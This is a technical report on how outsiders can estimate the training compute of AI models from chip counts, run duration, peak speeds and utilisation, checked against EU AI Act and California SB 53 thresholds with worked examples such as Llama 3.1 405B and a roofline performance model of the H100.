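# Estimating AI training compute from hardware performance models, without relying on developers' reports

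## What training compute is and why an outside estimate is wanted

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The largest language models take more than 10^25 FLOP. Laws in the European Union and California use compute thresholds to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny before anyone has tested what they can do. However, the figure for any particular model comes from the company that trained it. An outsider who wants to check that figure has to work it out from things the company does not wholly control, chiefly the chips and how long they ran.

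### What the chips do during training

An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. This calculation is called the forward pass. In training, software measures the error in the prediction, then traces it back through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed, which is called the backward pass. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

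Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. The model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and a layer multiplies that list by a table of parameters to produce a new list. Stacking the lists of many tokens makes this step a product of two tables. Multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 2mkn FLOP. Sending 4,096 tokens through a single table of 16,384 by 16,384 parameters therefore takes about 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP. The remaining steps, such as normalising the numbers between layers, take so few FLOP that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider it safe to ignore them in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

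An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic. The two main families are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which NVIDIA and others first built for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Makers state each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The peak depends on the number format, which determines how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed. NVIDIA's H100 GPU reaches close to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16. At that rate, a single chip would need more than three centuries to perform 10^25 FLOP, which is why Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s.

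Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction. Chipmakers count that instruction as two FLOP in the peak speeds on their datasheets, so anyone who counts it as one elsewhere in the calculation is off by a factor of two. They also advertise a higher speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Ordinary training does not use such matrices, so the right figure is the lower, "dense" one.

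No chip runs at its peak speed for long. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations the model's mathematics requires, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed while training was running. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the same ratio but counts every operation executed, including repeats. Developers often repeat operations to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and instead of storing them all, developers discard some and recompute them later. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so if a developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chips do four units of work where the mathematics requires three, and HFU is a third higher than MFU. A third ratio, average utilisation, divides the useful operations by the number the chips could have done at peak speed over the whole period,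 including stoppages. The "GPU utilisation" that common monitoring tools display is a different measure, the share of time a chip was busy with anything at all. It can be near 100% while the chip does arithmetic at well under half its peak speed.

### The thresholds, and who supplies the figure

The EU's AI Act sets its main training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold matches the most advanced models. Unless the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) persuades the Commission otherwise, it must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. California's SB 53, the Transparency in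 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends a count of training operations as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine, not as a measure of danger. Evaluations and risk assessments would follow. The count is attractive as a filter because a developer can know it before training starts, and others could in principle check it without seeing the model.

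The European figure may change. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models looked likely to exceed the threshold within months. Erben and colleagues had already recommended 10^26. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, gave companies more time on high-risk AI systems but left the obligations for general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation,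 so any comparison with it needs a date.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how a provider should estimate its training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The provider estimates the total before the large training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider monitors its compute use and notifies the Commission later if the total exceeds the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but the process still starts with the provider's own calculation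 from its own records.

The annex also lets providers use any estimation method, so long as the result is accurate, "in the providers' best judgement", to within 30% of the reported estimate. It allows this margin because some estimates are made before training ends, and outside estimates can be judged against the same margin. The 30% is measured from the reported figure, not the true one. If a provider reports 10 units, the true figure may be anywhere from 7 to 13, so the report can be up to 23% below the truth or 43% above it. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European threshold, when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over it.

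Besides honest error, Erben and colleagues name two concerns: a provider may under-report a run to escape the extra obligations, or may not declare it at all. They propose that providers calculate the figure in two different ways, so that a regulator can look for contradictions that suggest under-reporting. They concede that this would not expose fraud, since the provider supplies the inputs to both calculations. The two results can also differ by a factor of two without any misreporting, and they regard only a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. A provider willing to falsify its records could therefore understate a run's compute several times over and still look consistent, unless someone has an estimate from another source.

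### Two routes to a figure

One route counts the operations that the model's design requires. It is easiest for a dense transformer, the transformer being the architecture behind almost all current language models, and "dense" meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. In the forward pass each parameter is the factor in one multiplication, and one addition adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter and token. The backward pass has to find out two things for each layer: how the error changes with the layer's parameters, and how it changes with the layer's input, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Each takes a matrix multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter and token. The sum is 6, and for a model with P parameters and D training tokens

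C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that updating the parameters takes very little computation by comparison, because it happens once for a whole batch of tokens. The European Commission applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula leaves out part of attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the earlier ones, because that work grows with the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. One can estimate the omitted share from Epoch AI's operation counts for common layers. A standard layer of width d (the length of the list that stands for each token) has about 12d² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24d² FLOP per token. Comparing a token with s others adds about 4sd FLOP. Since each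 token is compared only with earlier ones, the average over a text of length s is half that, 2sd, and the omitted share is s/(12d). For texts of 8,192 tokens and a width of 16,384, the share is about 4%. Erben and colleagues made the full calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, about 5% of whose training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula. If all the training texts were very long, the short formula would be too inaccurate to use.

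The other route starts from the machines. With N chips running for L seconds, a peak speed of H FLOP/s and an average utilisation U,

C = N × L × H × U.

If the number of chips changes during the run, one applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Three of the four factors are fairly well established, but U is less certain, and one of the European Commission's own examples shows how much the estimate depends on it. For a language model with one billion parameters, the annex takes 370,000 H100 GPU-hours from the developer's documentation, assumes a utilisation of 50%, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6PD rule, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest token count the annex gives for any other model. Probably the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the GPU-hours covered work besides ordinary training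 passes, or both, but the question remains open because the annex gives no token count for this model.

The two routes agree better when more information is available. Erben and colleagues compared them on models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details and found that they gave similar results. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, in which the two estimates were within a factor of two of each other even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

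For an outsider, the two routes differ in who holds the inputs. Counting operations requires the number of parameters active for each token, the number of training tokens including repeats, and, for long texts, their typical length. Developers tend to treat all of this as a trade secret, and it leaves few traces outside the company. The hardware route requires the number and type of chips, the duration, the number format and the utilisation. Suppliers, cloud companies, landlords and power utilities may each know something about the chips and the duration, and a chip's peak speed in a given format is public. The developer holds the information on which format was used and the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware route to regulators largely because it requires less proprietary information. However, it covers everything that ran on the chips and cannot separate training from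 other work.

### What counts towards the total

The usual rules for counting training compute exclude many of the operations a chip executes and include some that take place on other machines or at another time. The Commission's annex sets out such rules, as does the 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
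|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Each operation counts the same | Each operation counts the same |
| Recomputation to save memory | Does not count | Does not count |
| Discarded experiments and branches | Do not count | Do not count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, rejected samples included, unless the data are public | No rule |
| Training reward models and other helper models | Does not count | No rule |
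| Merging separately trained models | Training of all the merged weights counts | All counts, if further joint training follows |
| Tolerance | 30% of the reported estimate | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

Because the compute count excludes recomputation, the hardware formula has to use model FLOP utilisation (MFU), or an average that also counts only useful operations. Measuring the chips' actual activity gives hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) instead, which can make the estimate a third too high, enough on its own to use up the Commission's margin.

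Operations count the same in every number format, but a cluster can do up to twice as many per hour in FP8 as in FP16. An estimator who doesn't know which format was used therefore faces an uncertainty of up to a factor of two. Some experimental models go further, restricting their parameters to one bit and replacing most multiplications with additions. For these models, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall as low as 0.16. They base that number on the energy each operation uses, which is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally.

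Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, so P in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. For example, a model might have 600 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token, and train on 15 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European line, whereas the full parameter count would give 5.4 × 10^25, well over it. The hardware route needs no such correction, since idle sub-networks use no computing time. Sources disagree on how to count training compute when a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, while the European Commission's rule on pre-existing weights points to the sum, 10^26.

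A failed run is easy to classify if the developer abandoned the whole experiment. It is less clear whether to count the work lost when a machine fault forces a run back to an earlier saved state and the chips have to repeat several hours of training. Neither document expressly covers this case. The more natural reading leaves out the lost steps, because the parameter changes they made were discarded. An outsider who multiplies chips by hours will include those steps unless the utilisation figure allows for stoppages and repeats.

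The hardest items are synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and their share of training compute is growing. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the long first phase on a broad mass of text) accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Erben and colleagues put the share of later phases at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, and training then strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its general principle is that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts, which seems to include both generating the attempts and training on them.

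Generating synthetic data can easily take more compute than training on it. Producing a token takes a forward pass, about 2P FLOP. If a developer keeps one sample in ten, as in an example the European Commission gives for synthetic data, each token kept takes 20P to generate, against 6P to train on when the same model does both. A calculation from training tokens alone would miss more than three quarters of the total. Erben and colleagues would prefer to leave synthetic data out, since one cannot tell from a dataset which model wrote it, but they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists it among the things to include. Two people can therefore reach different totals for the same run without either making a mistake, and an outside estimate is comparable with a developer's figure only if both count the same things.

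In this report, effective training compute means the useful operations a run performed, as opposed to what its chips could have done at peak speed. Many writers on AI progress instead use "effective compute" for a total adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, they count a run of 10^25 FLOP that uses it as 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the older method's terms. This adjusted total may track capability more closely, but the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 refer to operations actually performed, and measurements of the hardware could not show how good the algorithm was.

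### Calculating the utilisation instead of assuming it

Utilisation is the one factor in the hardware formula that an outsider can neither count nor look up. Published values for language models mostly fall between 20 and 60%, a range wide enough to put a run on either side of a threshold. A performance model, which is a calculation or simulation that predicts how long given hardware takes for a given job, can help narrow that range. A coarse functional performance model represents only what a chip does (compute, move data to and from memory, exchange data with other chips) and how long each of these takes, not its circuits or instructions. Its input is the workload, which consists of the AI model's shape, the batch size, the number format and the division of the work across chips. Its output is the time for one training step. Dividing the operations the step requires by that time, and by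 the combined peak speed of the chips, gives a predicted MFU. Because such a model needs little more than published specifications, an outsider can build one, compare its predictions with measurements on rented machines, and then apply it to a cluster that nobody outside the company can measure. The outsider still has to infer the workload, which the developer knows. The same is true of the compiler, the software that turns the AI model's code into instructions for a particular chip, which partly determines the actual speed.

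## A first estimate from chips, time and utilisation

The simplest way to use the hardware formula is to estimate each factor separately and multiply. An estimator identifies the chip and looks up its peak speed, works out how many chips ran and for how long, and chooses a utilisation. Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models, and its *Estimation* gives the rules it follows when a developer has not published a compute figure. Epoch AI counts operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation.

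One of its examples is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's blog post put the training at roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being the work of one NVIDIA V100 GPU for one day. The post did not name the number format, so Epoch AI assumed FP16, in which a V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. It also assumed a utilisation of 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day,

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

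Here the developer supplied the type of chip and the chip-days. For a closed model, an outsider may have to estimate those as well.

### Identifying and counting the chips

The developer's name used to be a good clue to the chip, since Google trained on its own TPUs and most others used NVIDIA GPUs, but some developers now use a mix. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 made up 35 to 70% of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of the 8-bit peak speed of an H100, so estimating compute from a chip count requires knowing which chips it covers.

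Satellite images can show when a data centre was built and how much cooling equipment surrounds it. The cooling equipment gives a rough limit on the power the site can use, but the images do not show which chips are inside. Dividing the site's power capacity by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips it can supply. An NVIDIA server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Epoch AI adds about 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 1,453 watts per GPU, so 100 megawatts can supply about 69,000 H100s.

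A power figure can mislead if it covers the whole site, including cooling, because the site draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment. It can also mislead if the chips are from a different generation than assumed. NVIDIA's later GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the 8-bit peak speed of an H100, so a megawatt of GB200s provides nearly 1.8 times the peak speed of a megawatt of H100s.

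A developer's spending can also be used to estimate how many chips it has access to. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on cloud computing at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-hour for all 8,760 hours of a year, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the same combined 8-bit peak speed as 209,000 H100s. The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000.

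Epoch AI applied both methods to OpenAI. For the end of 2025, power capacity gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and spending gave 1.64 million. The close match may be partly luck, because for the end of 2024 the spending method gave 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. The power method also relies on capacity figures that OpenAI disclosed, so it is not fully independent of the developer. The power and spending figures for Anthropic conflict more sharply. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or an error in either figure could explain the difference.

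Sales figures set an upper limit on the chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents, but that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months. Company filings rarely identify the buyer. NVIDIA's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of NVIDIA's revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, but the report doesn't give the number of chips.

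These figures describe a company's whole fleet, whereas a legal threshold applies to a single model. The rest of the fleet may be answering users' requests or running experiments. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, counting experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. Even a single cluster may do more than one job. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the cluster behind Llama 3.1 405B had about 24,000 GPUs, and pre-training used at most 16,000 of them.

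### Working out how long they ran

Developers seldom publish the dates of a training run. Cottier and colleagues found the length of a run hard to determine, but could more often estimate chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each ran. The formula needs only that product. Dividing the bill for renting the chips by the hourly price per chip also gives chip-hours.

Without such a figure, an outsider can still narrow down when the run took place, because it cannot start before the chips are working and must end before the model's release. This window may be much longer than the run itself. For example, the training data for Llama 3.1 405B extend to the end of 2023, and Meta released the model on 23 July 2024. If all 24,576 GPUs in the cluster had trained it for the 204 days between those dates, the run would have used 120 million GPU-hours. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a page that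 covers all three sizes of the model, reports 30.84 million, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The outsider's estimate would therefore be almost four times too high.

Earlier runs are also an unreliable guide to how long a new run lasted, because training time grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year among leading models released since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

### Looking up the peak speed

The peak speed is public, but it is easy to pick the wrong figure. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) for the H100 SXM, the usual data-centre version, in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. The number has an asterisk, and the footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet reads "With sparsity", so this is the higher speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero. When it introduced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary values of 1,000 teraFLOP/s for ordinary (dense) matrices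 and 2,000 for sparse ones. Its later instructions for benchmarking Llama 3.1 405B use the dense figures, 989 for BF16 and 1,979 for FP8.

| H100 SXM, peak speed in teraFLOP/s | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16 or BF16) | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The number 1,979 therefore appears twice, once as a sparse 16-bit speed and once as a dense 8-bit speed. Copying it without its label can double the estimate. Speed also depends on the version of the chip. The H100 PCIe, which fits an ordinary server slot, is 24% slower than the SXM in the same format.

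If the developer has not named the number format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's matrix units wherever the chip supports it. This may underestimate the compute of a run in FP8, though usually by less than a factor of two, because such a run may reach a smaller share of the higher peak. For example, an H100 performs 396 teraFLOP/s at 40% of its 16-bit peak and 594 teraFLOP/s, or 50% more, at 30% of its 8-bit peak. A utilisation figure is therefore usable only with the peak speed it was measured against. Counts in H100-equivalents are based on the 8-bit peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so multiplying them by that speed and by a utilisation that a developer measured against the 16-bit peak gives twice the correct result.

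### Choosing a utilisation

Epoch AI initially advised assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other neural networks. The figure for language models was lower because they are too big for one chip, and moving data between chips takes time. Epoch AI based this advice on a few published values. The estimates were 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 39% for Google's GShard, both large language models. Researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had reached 43 to 52% utilisation when they set out to maximise it, and Google had reported 56.5% for its LaMDA model.

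Epoch AI now puts typical utilisation for large distributed training runs at 30 to 50%. When a developer doesn't report utilisation, Epoch looks at comparable models from about the same time, but it had figures for only 22 of the 63 leading models since 2018 in its study. Utilisation among these rose by about 10% a year, but the evidence of a trend is weak because the 90% interval runs from no growth to 20%. The sample may also overstate typical utilisation, because developers have more reason to publish good results than poor ones.

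### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try the method on a model whose operations one can also count. At the dense 16-bit peak, 30.84 million GPU-hours correspond to

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.

A utilisation of 40% gives an estimate of 4.4 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's range of 30 to 50% gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25. The short operation count is 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the same figure. The middle estimate is 16% too high, and the range runs from 13% too low to 45% too high, even though the chip-hours came from the developer. With the sparse peak speed and a utilisation of 50%, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, although the model used less than 40% of that amount.

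Dividing the operation count by 1.10 × 10^26 gives the run's average utilisation, about 35%. Meta reports a higher MFU: 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in the final stage with very long texts. Part of the gap comes from stoppages, which MFU does not count. In one 54-day period, the run had 466 interruptions, almost nine a day. Automatic recovery dealt with nearly all of them, and Meta says that useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. An MFU of 41% for 90% of the time gives an average of 37% over all the elapsed time.

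The rest of the gap may come from how one counts operations. The short formula omits part of the attention computation, which MFU figures often include. NVIDIA's MFU formula for this model counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the short formula gives. Meta does not explain its method, but its reported MFU of 38% at 131,072 tokens suggests that it counts attention too. At that length, the omitted part adds about two thirds to the total, so if the 38% left it out, the chips would have been working at 63% of their peak, far above anything else Meta reports for this run. Using the fuller count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP by Erben and colleagues raises the average utilisation to 37%, the same as the figure that allows for stoppages.

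The match is not conclusive, because Meta describes the GPU-hours as the total GPU time required to train each model and does not say whether that includes fine-tuning after pre-training. If it does, pre-training took fewer hours, and its average utilisation was higher than 37%. The check also uses Meta's numbers on both sides, so it shows that they are consistent with each other, but an outsider could not have confirmed the GPU-hours this way.

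### Estimates for closed models

Estimates are much rougher when the developer publishes less. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its estimates of the model's FLOP and GPU-hours rest largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as "often vague". At 40% of the 16-bit peak, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 350 million H100-hours, or 100,000 H100s running for 146 days. An outsider could compare that with the size and opening dates of xAI's data centres, but this would show only whether such a run was possible.

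Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty for a model of this kind. Generating attempts at a task one token at a time usually uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pre-training does. If half of a run's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at a third of the pre-training utilisation, the total compute would be a third lower than an estimate that applied the pre-training figure to the whole run.

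For other closed models, even the chip-hours are missing. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred a total between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is from just above the European threshold to the Californian one. It estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 by comparing the model with smaller or earlier ones, whose compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI also fits curves to the test scores of models with known compute, and uses them to estimate how much compute is normally needed to reach a closed model's scores. This works best for models with similarly efficient algorithms.

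Epoch AI's confidence labels correspond to 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be better than its label suggests. An estimate still counts as "confident" if only utilisation is unknown, but a missing number format alone can move it to "likely". MedBERT's developers reported training the small medical language model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4's estimate is "speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the duration. The European Commission's 30% margin for providers is far narrower than any of these intervals.

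Public estimates seem to be falling behind the largest runs. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question opened that September, cites Grok 4 as the largest model by Epoch AI's estimates. In July 2026, Epoch AI still called it the largest known training run. The reason is more likely a lack of published evidence about newer models than a halt in growth. A tenth of the fleet that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, running for 100 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, would perform 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also projects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but this number comes from extending past trends, so a regulator cannot use it to identify the models.

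### How the errors combine

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error of 20% in one of them changes the result by 20%. When several inputs are uncertain and their errors are independent, some will be too high while others are too low, and they partly cancel. The usual approximation is to square the percentage errors, add them and take the square root. Suppose the chip count is uncertain by 20%, the duration by 15% and the utilisation by 25%, which is what a range of 30 to 50% around a middle value of 40% amounts to. The combined error is

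√(0.20² + 0.15² + 0.25²) = √0.125 ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

All three uncertainties must be expressed in the same way. If they are 90% bounds, the combined 35% is also a 90% bound. If they are standard deviations, the true value lies within about 35% of the estimate only two-thirds of the time, and a 90% interval extends by a factor of nearly 1.8 in each direction.

The errors may not be independent. If the chip count and the duration both come from a company that exaggerates its projects, both will be too high. Their errors then add up to 35%, and including utilisation raises the combined error to 43%. The rule also does not suit a choice between two peak speeds. An estimator who does not know whether a run used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic should make a separate estimate for each, because an average would describe neither case.

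In this example, utilisation contributes the most to the combined error. An exact utilisation figure would reduce that error from 35% to 25%, compared with 29% for an exact chip count and 32% for an exact duration. Even reducing the error in utilisation from 25% to 10% would bring the combined error down to 27%. A performance model could improve the utilisation estimate, whereas better figures for chips and duration depend on finding new evidence about a particular company.

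## Modelling one accelerator

A coarse functional performance model treats a chip as a short list of parts, each of which performs one kind of action at a fixed rate. The time for an action is the amount of work divided by the rate. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the list looks like this:

| Part | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | Multiply blocks of numbers and add the products | FLOP ÷ 989 teraFLOP/s |
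| Ordinary arithmetic units | All other arithmetic | FLOP ÷ a much lower speed |
| On-chip memory and cache | Supply data the chip is about to use or reuse | Bytes ÷ cache bandwidth |
| Main memory | Supplies parameters and stores results | Bytes ÷ 3.35 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | Exchange data | Bytes ÷ link bandwidth, plus a short delay |

Bandwidth is the number of bytes a memory or link can move per second, and 1 TB/s is 10^12 bytes per second. The rates differ widely. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiply Accelerators*, the matrix units of an H100 are several times faster than its ordinary ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in 16 bits takes up 34 megabytes, which the chip can read from main memory in about 10 microseconds. *Evaluating Cross-Architecture Performance Modeling of Distributed ML Workloads Using StableHLO* (Svedas, Laubeuf and colleagues, 2026) gives the bandwidth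 of the links between H100s in one server as 150 GB/s, so sending the same table to a neighbouring GPU takes about 220 microseconds.

A full list of parts would be much longer. Berkeley Lab's slide deck *Roofline on Manycore* lists more than a dozen quantities that affect speed and explains that modellers often treat a system as if one or a few of them dominated.

The term "functional performance model" also has an older meaning, from research on computers that combine different kinds of processor. *Data Partitioning with a Functional Performance Model of Heterogeneous Processors* (Lastovetsky and Reddy, 2007) used it for a model in which a processor's speed is a function of problem size. *Design and implementation of self-adaptable parallel algorithms for scientific computing* (Lastovetsky, Reddy and colleagues) defines the speed as s(x) = x/t(x), where t(x) is the measured time for x units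 of work. Software can use these functions to divide a job so that all the processors finish together. Building the whole function takes a lot of machine time, because each point requires running the code on the machine. A model built from published specifications needs no such runs, but it must also account for the effect of size on speed.

### The roofline model

The simplest useful model has only two parts, the arithmetic units and the main memory. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) proposed it to help programmers find out what was slowing their code down. According to Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts*, Williams had applied a forerunner of the model to IBM's Cell processor when he could get neither the chip nor a simulator of it, which is closer to what an outsider estimating training compute has to do.

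Suppose an operation requires F FLOP and moves B bytes to or from main memory, on a chip with peak speed P and memory bandwidth W. The arithmetic alone takes F/P seconds and the memory transfer alone takes B/W. A chip can do both at once, fetching the next block of data while it works on the current one. If the overlap is perfect, the slower of the two activities determines the time:

time = max(F/P, B/W).

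Dividing F by this time gives the highest speed the operation can reach:

speed = min(P, W × F/B).

The ratio F/B is the operational intensity, the number of FLOP per byte moved. The attainable speed rises in proportion to this ratio until it reaches P at the ridge point, where F/B equals P/W, and then stays level. On an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the ridge point is 989/3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Below this value memory limits the speed, and above it arithmetic does. B includes only traffic with main memory, so a number that the chip reuses from its cache counts once.

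Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MKN FLOP. If the chip reads both matrices once and writes the result once, at two bytes per number, it moves 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. The table compares two cases with K = N = 4,096.

| | M = 4,096 | M = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.37 × 10^11 | 2.15 × 10^9 |
| Bytes | 1.01 × 10^8 | 3.46 × 10^7 |
| Operational intensity (FLOP per byte) | 1,365 | 62 |
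| Arithmetic time (microseconds) | 139 | 2.2 |
| Memory time (microseconds) | 30 | 10.3 |
| Predicted share of peak speed | 100% | 21% |

Arithmetic speed limits the square multiplication. The multiplication with 64 rows takes a 64th of the FLOP but still moves about a third of the bytes, because the chip has to read the whole K × N matrix regardless of the number of rows. The chip therefore spends most of that multiplication waiting for memory. With these values of K and N, about 345 rows are enough to reach the ridge point.

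In a language model, each of the M rows represents a token. A training step processes thousands of tokens at once in each layer, so its multiplications are usually well above the ridge point. When a model generates text, it adds one token at a time to each text, so generating 64 texts at once gives only 64 rows. Reinforcement learning involves generating text, which is one reason its utilisation tends to be lower than in pre-training.

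The ridge point also shows why a utilisation measured on one generation of chips may not hold for the next. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* works through a multiplication with M = K = 8,192 and N = 128, which has an operational intensity of 124. The ridge point of the older V100 is 139, so this multiplication could reach 89% of that chip's peak. On an H100 it could reach only 42%, because peak speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth.

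The number format also matters. Storing and multiplying everything in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the peak speed and halves the bytes, so the 64-row multiplication would take half as long and still reach 21% of the doubled peak. If the developer kept the matrices in 16 bits and converted them to 8 bits only for the arithmetic, the multiplication would take as long as before and reach about 10% of the doubled peak.

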